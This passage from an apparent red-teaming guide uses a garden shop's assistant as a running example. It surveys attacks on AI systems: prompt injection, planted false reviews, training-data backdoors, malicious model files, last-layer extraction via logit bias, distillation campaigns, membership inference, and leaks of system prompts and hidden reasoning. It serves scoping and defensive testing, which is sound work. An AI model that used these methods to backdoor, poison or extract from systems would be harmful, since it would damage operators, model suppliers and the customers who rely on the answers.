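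Attacks also differ in how many queries they need. OWASP's *Input threats* estimates that evasion takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many with full knowledge. An *adversarial patch*, a small altered area such as a sticker, may take tens. A transfer attack takes none, because the attacker develops it on a similar model before using it on the real one. At one query per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week, which gives staff time to notice. But if the shop uses a popular open-source classifier, the attacker can develop the attack on their own copy without querying the shop's system.

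Evasion is relevant to the garden shop even without automatic photo refunds, because a filter that sorts customers' messages into safe and dangerous is a classifier. A customer could look for a wording that keeps a message's meaning but changes the filter's decision. When the team went through the OWASP AI Exchange's questions, it answered that its model doesn't classify anything. That is true of the model that writes the answers, but not of such a filter, so the team should answer the question for each component.

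### Inputs that waste computation

An attacker can overload a website with a flood of requests, but a few well-chosen requests may be enough to overload a language model, because the computation needed for an answer depends heavily on the input. The model calculates each output token separately, so generating 30,000 tokens of reasoning and text takes roughly 100 times as much computation as generating 300. Long inputs also require more computation because, in the standard design, the model relates every token to the tokens before it. Doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of these comparisons.

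A limit on the number of messages gives little protection here. If each account may send 50 messages a day and every message costs as much as 100 ordinary ones, one account can use the equivalent of 5,000 a day. The shop needs to limit the length of inputs and outputs and the total cost per account. An outsider can also get around limits on their own account by planting a review that makes the assistant write extremely long answers, so that customers who ask about the product run up the shop's bill.

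NIST's attack index lists these "energy-latency" attacks only under predictive AI, so a team that looks up its chatbot under generative AI won't find them by that name. The team also measures these attacks differently from the others, by recording the tokens, time and money each request uses and comparing them with those for normal questions. One expensive request can show that a limit is missing, and sending it is much safer than trying to bring down a supplier's service that other companies use.

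### Which input attacks belong in the scope

These attacks share an entrance, but different facts about the system make them relevant.

| Attack | In scope if | Out of scope if | At the garden shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Users can type freely, and disobeying the operator could cause a loss | The output affects only the user who asked, and the model has no tools or secrets | In: the assistant can issue refunds |
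| Indirect prompt injection | The model reads text from outsiders, including text that users paste | The operator or the user wrote everything the model reads | In: reviews, courier notes and price lists |
| Jailbreaking | The model could give dangerous help, and users can influence its input | Users can only choose from fixed questions | In: poisons; the supplier tests for weapons knowledge |
| Evasion | Some component classifies inputs, and someone would gain from an error | No component classifies inputs, or nobody would gain from an error | In for the message filter |
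| Resource exhaustion | Some inputs cost far more than others | Tested limits already keep the cost of every request low | In, with a few requests on the staging copy |

A login requirement or rate limit is not a reason to exclude indirect injection from scope, because the attacker may need to plant only one text, and users with valid accounts trigger the attack when their requests retrieve it. A low published success rate is not a reason either, since the assistant may retrieve a planted review of a popular product hundreds of times a day. If the review also contains false facts, a model that resists every injection could still repeat them, because doing so doesn't require following any instructions.

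## Poisoning of training data, models and retrieved documents

In a *poisoning* attack, an attacker tampers with something the system relies on, and the harm comes later, when somebody else uses the system. For example, an attacker might plant a review claiming that a slug killer is harmless to dogs. If a garden shop's AI assistant repeats this to a customer, a dog may die, even though the review contained no instructions and every component worked as its designers intended.

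Attackers can poison a system in four places, and each one needs different tests.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training or fine-tuning data | Before or during training | Someone publishes web pages that a developer later collects as training data |
| Model poisoning | The model's weights, or the program that trains it | During training, or before the model goes into use | Someone with an engineer's stolen password changes the training program |
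| Malicious model file | The file that contains a model, or the code that comes with it | Before the victim downloads it | A copy of a popular model steals passwords from the computer that loads it |
| Knowledge poisoning | Documents that the system retrieves | While the system is in use | The false review |

Data poisoning and model poisoning change what a model has learned, so its owner usually has to retrain or replace it. A malicious model file attacks the computer, and the model inside the file may work perfectly. Knowledge poisoning leaves the model unchanged, and the owner can end it by deleting the poisoned document and any copy in the search index.

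### How a backdoor stays hidden

Poisoned data could make a model worse at everything, but its developer would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns anything else. Each training step adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the training text slightly better. If nonsense always follows an odd phrase in the training data, the model improves its predictions by learning to write nonsense after that phrase. Since the phrase hardly ever appears elsewhere, this has almost no effect on the model's other answers or its test scores.

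In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor, which could make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. On standard tests of general ability, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

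The researchers compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, and any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts with the file paths, compared with 10.5% with the rare string. An average success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the higher figure. But an agent at that company would process such paths regularly, and the attacker would need no access to the company's computers.

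### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so they looked harder to poison under this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against it. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently.

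The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor worked if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

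The researchers measured gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means roughly that each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

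The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, and the poison therefore made up

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

of its training data. For the smallest model, which read 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. If the percentage had determined success, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. A possible reason why 250 were enough is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

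The backdoor in this experiment made models write gibberish, a simple behaviour that does little harm, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for more harmful behaviours or larger models. Souly and colleagues also didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

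Hu and colleagues fill part of this gap, since their backdoor was harmful and survived further training. But they used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. They also tried much smaller amounts, and the attack still worked occasionally with 500,000 poisoned tokens (0.0005% of the data), which is close to the amount in those documents.

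Neither experiment shows that an outsider has poisoned a leading commercial model. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Getting text in may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set, which is a larger share than in either experiment.

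The results on fine-tuning are more relevant to the garden shop. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, and used poisoned examples to make it comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. So if the shop fine-tuned a model on its customers' conversations, having many honest customers would do little to protect it. One customer with a limit of 50 conversations a day could contribute 250 in five days. Whether that would be enough depends on the backdoor and on how the shop selects conversations.

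### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can run a harmful program as soon as someone at a company loads it, before the model answers any questions. Many model files use *pickle*, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call almost any Python function, so an attacker can add one that starts the harmful program.

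Pickle files remain common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined models with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that 44.9% of their repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. SafeTensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and is much safer.

Another defence is a restricted loader, which refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. But in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, the standard restricted loader couldn't load at least one model, and some software libraries switch it off for this reason. Scanners instead look for functions known to be dangerous, but the researchers built two malicious files that got past two leading scanners.

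Some models also come with their own code, which runs during loading if the user agrees to trust it. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 (1.74%) of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories. They describe how attackers can exploit it by publishing a malicious copy of a good model, taking over a trusted publisher's account, or tampering with the files on their way to the user. A publisher's good reputation helps protect against malicious copies but makes a stolen account more dangerous.

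ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026, the security company JFrog found fake models on Hugging Face that stole passwords and other credentials from anyone who loaded them and trusted their code. One contained no weights, yet Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

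A safer file format does not prevent every attack. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3,273,389 public repositories that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Most of this activity involved GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. The attackers hid a Windows program at the end of the file and later changed the template that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. The attack works only if a person or an agent runs the command. A download doesn't prove that this happened, so the number of victims may be much lower than 2,428. However, the scan may have missed other malicious models, because it could find only the kinds of attack it was designed to detect.

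### False facts in the document store

For knowledge poisoning to work, the search software has to retrieve the planted text, and the text has to change the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search software turns the question and each stored text into lists of numbers, and passes the model the texts whose lists are most similar to the question's. A planted text that only repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but wouldn't give the model a false answer. The paper's planted texts therefore have two parts, one for each condition.

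They added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts. They got the false answer they wanted for 97% of the questions in one dataset, without access to the search model or the language model. The planted texts for each question made up about one in 536,000 of the collection, but the size of a collection gives little protection because the language model receives only the few texts at the top of the search results.

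Many current systems have a *reranker*, a second model that compares the question with each search result more carefully and keeps the best results. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested older attacks and a new one of their own with and without a reranker. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer when they planted five documents per question.

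| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| New attack, without access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The reranker stopped nearly all of the planted instructions but far fewer of the false statements. A team that tested only with PoisonedRAG would also overestimate the protection, since an attacker who tailored documents to the reranker roughly doubled the success rate. An attacker with access to the reranker succeeded on 58.6% of the questions with a single planted document.

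These tests used a small language model from 2024, but attacks with false documents also work on newer models. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that attacks worked in 7 of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 against Llama 4, though 15 scenarios are too few to estimate success rates precisely.

Splitting documents into short passages can also weaken an attack. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that with the shortest passages they tried, the best passage from a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. The figure was 81% for an attack they designed to account for splitting. The garden shop can't rely on splitting for protection because a short review would probably stay in one piece.

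If an assistant searches the web, its document store includes every page that strangers can edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that write reports from many web searches. For related questions, the agents often retrieved the same few pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The researchers simulated adding as few as 13 words to one such page. The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned what the attacker wanted to promote. Multiplying these ranges gives an overall success rate of about 22% to 39%. Excluding pages that users can edit stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

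### Why talking to the model reveals so little

Repeating a test many times can reveal an attack that rarely succeeds, but it fails to reveal a backdoor because the harmful behaviour almost never appears without the trigger. When Hu and colleagues left the trigger, a rare string, out of their test prompts, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the models never produced it.

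Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is an arbitrary string. There are 50¹⁰ strings of ten characters from an alphabet of 50, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 3,000 years. Testers have a better chance of finding triggers that occur naturally, such as a company's name in a file path. It takes little effort to include the organisation's real product names, folder names and document styles in tests, but finding nothing this way is only weak evidence that the model has not been poisoned.

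Testers can also easily miss knowledge poisoning, even though it needs no secret trigger. The false claim appears only when someone asks about its subject, and it looks like any other answer. A tester who doesn't know whether the slug killer is safe for dogs won't notice the mistake. The false review may also be missing from the staging copy.

### What to test instead

The team can check where each dataset, model file and document came from and who could have changed it since. For a downloaded model, the team compares the file's hash with the one its publisher announced. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the publisher computed the hash, but it doesn't help if the publisher's own version was already poisoned. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists origin checks and detailed rules on who may retrieve what among the defences for document stores. Only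 the supplier can screen the billions of web pages used to train a rented model, and even the supplier can't check them one by one.

A team can also plant a harmless poison in a copy of the system. At the garden shop, testers could copy the real reviews to the staging site and add a fake one that gives the capacity of a ten-litre watering can as seven litres. They would then ask about the can in many ways and record how often the search retrieves the review and how often the assistant repeats the false figure. If the search often retrieves the review but the assistant answers from the product page instead, the poison meets the retrieval condition but not the generation condition. Afterwards, the testers would delete the review and ask again to check that it has gone from the search index too.

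The team needs to define success carefully, because an assistant may mention a false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one false passage for each of 100 questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the replies, but a language model judge found that only 35 endorsed it. With the TrustRAG defence on, 60 replies still contained the false answer, but the number endorsing it fell to 11. A team that only searched for the words would have concluded that the defence had no effect. The judge was unsure about nine or ten replies in each group, so people should read the doubtful ones.

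The team can test training in a similar way by adding examples that link an invented word to a harmless reply, such as a line about tulips, to a copy of the fine-tuning data. It then checks whether the data screening removes them and, if not, whether the usual tests of the finished model detect the planted behaviour. For model files, it can use a file that only writes a line to a log when someone loads it, and check whether the company's download process blocks it. These tests measure how well the company's checks work, but they can't establish whether a real attacker has already planted something else.

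The most direct test for knowledge poisoning is to find out who can write to the document store. Testers log in as each attacker they have profiled and try to add or change a document. For example, they check whether a customer can review a product without buying it, or whether a supplier can edit a description after the shop has approved it. They also check whether any employee can put a price list in the shared folder that the office assistant searches. Most of these checks have a yes-or-no answer, so a few attempts are enough.

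Testers must not plant false claims on public websites, where real people would read them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by changing the search results before they reached the agent, which left the live pages unchanged.

### When poisoning is in scope

| Attack | In scope if | Out of scope if | At the garden shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The organisation trains or fine-tunes a model on open datasets, users' conversations or contractors' work | It trains nothing | Out, until someone proposes training on conversations |
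| Model poisoning | The organisation trains or stores models that staff or outside software could alter | It only rents models | Left to the supplier |
| Malicious model file | Anyone downloads models, even for an experiment | Staff use only rented models, and technical controls block downloads | In, because of the search software |
| Knowledge poisoning | Outsiders or many employees can add or edit documents, or the system searches the web | A few named people control every document, and tests confirm that nobody else can | In: reviews, suppliers' pages and the shared folder |

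The entry for model files may apply to the shop even though its developers rent the model that writes the answers. Their open-source search software may use a small, downloaded model to turn text into numbers. The team should therefore ask where every model in the system came from, including rerankers and filters.

Continuous learning can bring data poisoning into scope even if nobody decided to start a training project. The supplier of a rented model might offer to improve it using the shop's conversations, and a developer could accept by ticking a box in the settings. An agent that saves notes for later sessions also creates a store that an attacker could poison.

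If a document store is private, the red team can reasonably rule out attacks by anonymous outsiders, but not by employees or suppliers. For example, if only two people can approve documents for the office assistant, the team can reasonably leave out attacks by customers and instead test what happens when one of the two approves a supplier's false price list without reading it.

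## Extraction of models, training data and hidden instructions

*Extraction* takes something valuable out of a system, often through the same chat box or programming interface that honest customers use. Some attackers want the model's parameters, or weights. A rival company may want only to build another model that behaves the same way. Other attackers want the training data, such as private emails in a fine-tuning set, or the instructions and other hidden text that the model receives while it is running. Who is harmed depends on what is taken. If someone copies the model behind the garden shop's assistant, the supplier loses money, but if someone obtains the assistant's instructions, the shop is harmed.

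### Solving for a simple model

Suppose a payment company estimates the probability *p* that an order is fraudulent with logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β))

Here *x* is a list of *d* inputs, *w* contains one weight for each input, and β is a constant. The attacker chose *x*, and the service returned *p*. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β,

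which is a linear equation with *d* + 1 unknowns. Each query supplies one such equation, so *d* + 1 suitable queries reveal the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, described this attack and tried their methods on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon.

With two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Order value (hundreds of euros) | Account age (years) | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) |
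|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.953 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0 |

An extra hundred euros raises the last column by 2, so the weight for order value is 2. Two extra years lower it by 1, so the weight for account age is −0.5, and β must be −1. The attacker can now search for fraudulent orders that score low without sending the company another query. If all three orders had come from new accounts, the attacker could not have worked out the weight for account age. Random inputs avoid this kind of problem with high probability, according to *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020). *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy such models without error.

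Rounding the probabilities hardly helps. If the company returned whole percentages, the attacker in this example would still get weights of about 1.95 and −0.50. If it returned only "accept" or "reject", the attacker would have no equations to solve but could still train a copy of the model on the decisions. Tramèr and colleagues found this attack less effective but potentially harmful.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

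Nobody can solve a whole large language model this way, but its last layer is simple enough to attack. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked backwards from the model's output. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's *hidden width*. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

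A tiny model might have a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are always *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The prompt determines *a* and *b*, so all four scores depend on only two numbers. An attacker who collects the scores for many prompts can take any two answers that aren't multiples of each other and combine them to produce every other answer. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be combined to produce all the others, so the matrix of collected scores has rank 2, which is the hidden width.

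The same holds for a real model. Its score matrix is the product *W* × *H*, where *H* contains the hidden lists, and the rank of this product cannot exceed *h*. The attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and sees where the rank stops growing. Because computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where further independent components became negligible. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, this gave an estimate of 2,047. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation also recovers *W*, apart from multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

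Commercial services did not return every token's score, but some returned enough information to recover them. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (*logit bias*). An attacker could raise the scores of four unlikely tokens at a time to bring them into the top five, compare their log-probabilities with that of a fifth token, and subtract the added bias. Recovering the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

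With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested is to refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be combined. The attack would still be possible, because attackers could work out the scores from the model's choice of words.

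The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the equivalent layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. The attack shows that a minor interface option can determine whether an attack is possible, so a team scoping a test of a model provider should list every value the interface returns and every setting users can change.

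### Copying behaviour by distillation

A rival can imitate a model without its weights by collecting enough of its answers. In *distillation*, developers send many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on the replies. The student can have a different size and design, and it learns mostly what the prompts covered. Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The current dispute is about companies that allegedly distil a competitor's model in secret, against its terms of use.

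In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used the results to train its R1 and V3 models. Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

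Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five:

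| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies by intensity. DeepSeek's daily average was higher than Moonshot's. Lawfare describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. For comparison, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained of a campaign of over 100,000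 requests to its Gemini model.

China's commerce ministry calls the American allegations groundless and describes distillation as a common and neutral practice, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July, before the September reports, Shen (2026) quoted researchers in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* who pointed to a lack of evidence about Kimi K3. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relays a later report that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's newest models benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra.

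Anthropic can count exchanges on its own servers, so the totals are probably the most reliable part of its case. Linking the accounts to a particular company takes more inference. Outsiders can't inspect the data behind that inference, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. How much a student model gained is even harder to establish, because that would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without Claude's answers.

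The account numbers are useful for scoping, regardless of who was behind the accounts. Anthropic reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so a daily limit of 50 per account would not have slowed it down. The same limit would have reduced Alibaba's traffic, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each. Just Security describes a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests to hide the pattern. A team testing a provider's defences should therefore spread its queries over many test accounts and check whether the monitoring connects them.

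The team also needs a measure of success. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy that does the task well from one that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. A competitor wants the first kind, but someone planning to evade a fraud filter wants the second, so that an attack developed on the copy will also work on the original.

### Finding out what a model learned from

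Suppose the garden shop fine-tuned a model on old customer emails. Three attacks could then reveal something about the customers:

- *Membership inference* tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who already has one of Anna's emails might use it to find out whether the shop trained on it.
- *Model inversion* reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs. With a face recogniser, an attacker could keep adjusting an image until the model was confident that it showed Anna. The result may look like her without matching any photo in the training set.
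- *Verbatim data extraction* gets the model to reproduce training text word for word, such as the sentence in which Anna gave her address.

Membership inference usually relies on models predicting text better if they were trained on it. The attacker measures how well the model predicts a record and guesses that it was in the training data if the result passes a threshold. Some ordinary sentences are easy to predict anyway, so the attack also produces false alarms.

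These false alarms make average accuracy a misleading measure. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 emails and the shop trained on 1,000 of them. One attack flags 60% of the members but also 40% of the non-members. That is 600 correct flags and 39,600 false ones, so a flagged email has only a 1.5% chance of being a member. A second attack flags just 5% of the members but only 0.01% of the non-members. That is 50 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so a flagged email has an 83% chance of being a member. Averaging the accuracy on members and non-members gives the first attack 60% and the second 52.5%, although only the second provides good evidence that a particular email was in the training data. A report should therefore give the share of members found, the *true-positive rate*, at a stated low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

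Results on language models have mostly been weak. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares older attacks, most of which had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.59. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 10%, most of them found between 14% and 18% of the members. At those rates, an attack on the shop's 100,000 emails would correctly flag up to 180 members and wrongly flag 9,900 non-members. One control, which used only the words in each record and not the model, scored 0.49. A control like this checks whether the text alone gives members away. If the members were all older emails, for example, a test might detect their date rather than their use in training.

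Stronger attacks train many *reference models*, some with the record in question and some without, to learn how including it changes a model's output. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled one of the strongest attacks to models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few attackers could afford to train so many models, and attacking a leading commercial model this way would cost far more.

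An attack that performs poorly on average may still expose some records, since a model may memorise unusual or often repeated text. The team can test for this by adding invented sentences, each with a random six-digit number, to a copy of the fine-tuning data and asking the model trained on it to complete them. The model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a number, so a correct completion is good evidence of memorisation. The team should add some sentences once and others ten times, because emails often quote earlier messages, so a customer's address may appear more often than expected.

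Without such markers, testers have to compare suspicious output with the actual training data to distinguish leaks from text the model invented, such as a convincing email from a customer who doesn't exist.

### Hidden instructions and reasoning

The garden shop's assistant receives its system prompt as text, so it can repeat, summarise or translate it. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret may make leaks less frequent, but the model can fail to follow that instruction. Other hidden text, such as tool descriptions, notes from earlier sessions and retrieved documents, can leak in the same way, and an attacker may also reach it through prompt injection.

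The harm from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. A leak is harmless if the shop's prompt only sets a friendly tone, but if it includes the rule that refunds under €30 need no photo, a customer can claim €29 every time. A password in the prompt is a fault even if no tester extracts it, and the shop should remove it before the exercise starts.

Model providers have a similar problem with hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its final answer. This text is valuable for distillation because it shows the student model the steps as well as the result. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that began in July. The operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to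 China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, gives the scale as 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

Anthropic describes a similar weakness. In place of Claude's full reasoning, its service returned a coded reference that later requests could use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. Both the code and the storage worked as designed, but the model could read the hidden text and write it out. Another company made more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then ran a larger campaign using the few that worked.

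A red team can put a random marker in the system prompt of a test copy and look for it in the answers. Finding the marker shows that the text is real, which matters because a model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones. But searching only for the marker misses paraphrases. Anthropic reports that one attacker had Claude translate its reasoning into other languages, which would also get past a filter that looks for exact wording. The red team should therefore count the objective as met if an answer reveals a named fact, such as the €30 threshold, in any form.

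### Side channels

A *side-channel* attack extracts information from how a system runs, such as its timing, memory use or the size of its encrypted messages. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. Limiting what the model writes doesn't stop this, because the attacker doesn't need to read its answers. Testing for these attacks requires specialists and usually access to the hardware. It is mainly relevant to organisations that run valuable models on shared machines.

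### Four questions for the scope

| Question | What the answer can rule out | At the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Whose model is it? | A company that rents its model can leave theft of the parameters and distillation to the supplier | Rented |
| Is the data private? | Membership inference, inversion and data extraction matter little if the training data was public; prompt leakage matters little if the prompt contains nothing useful | The shop has trained no model, but its prompt contains refund rules |
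| How detailed are the outputs? | Without scores or probabilities, equation-solving and the 2024 attack on the last layer generally fail | The chat window shows only text |
| How many queries can an attacker make? | A low limit across all accounts makes distillation impractical | Irrelevant to prompt leakage, which may take one message |

The team should check the third answer by inspecting the data that reaches the browser, because a developer may have left confidence scores in the server's replies even though the page doesn't display them. Given these answers, the garden shop would test for leakage of its system prompt and leave out the other extraction attacks until someone proposes training a model on customers' emails.

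The risk that someone breaks into a server and steals a model's weights requires a different test. An intruder with an administrator's password can copy the file without querying the model, so rounded outputs and query limits offer no protection. Penetration testers would examine who can read the file, how staff log in, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer out of the network. An organisation that hosts its own valuable model needs both tests. The garden shop has no weights file, but it has the key that lets its software use the rented model. Anthropic reports that resellers often use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the shop's penetration test should include where it keeps that key.

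## Testing whether a model will help cause harm

*Misuse elicitation* means trying to get a model to help someone harm a third party. For example, a customer might ask a garden shop's assistant how to poison a neighbour's dog. The assistant may work exactly as its developers built it, leak nothing, and answer clearly and accurately. Successful attacks are easy to overlook in the logs because they look like ordinary helpful answers.

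In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list harmful assistance under misuse, the attacker's goal of getting around restrictions such as the system prompt or the model's training to refuse. An attacker with ordinary access might use a jailbreak. One who can retrain the model, through a fine-tuning service or because its weights are public, may be able to remove the refusals altogether.

This definition assumes that a restriction exists. If the shop's assistant had no restrictions, a customer who got a poisoning plan from it would not have circumvented anything, but the dog would be in the same danger. The taxonomy also leaves out kinds of misuse, because the same techniques tend to work for many of them. A team that has chosen its jailbreaks therefore still has to decide which harmful requests to test.

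### Where the topics come from

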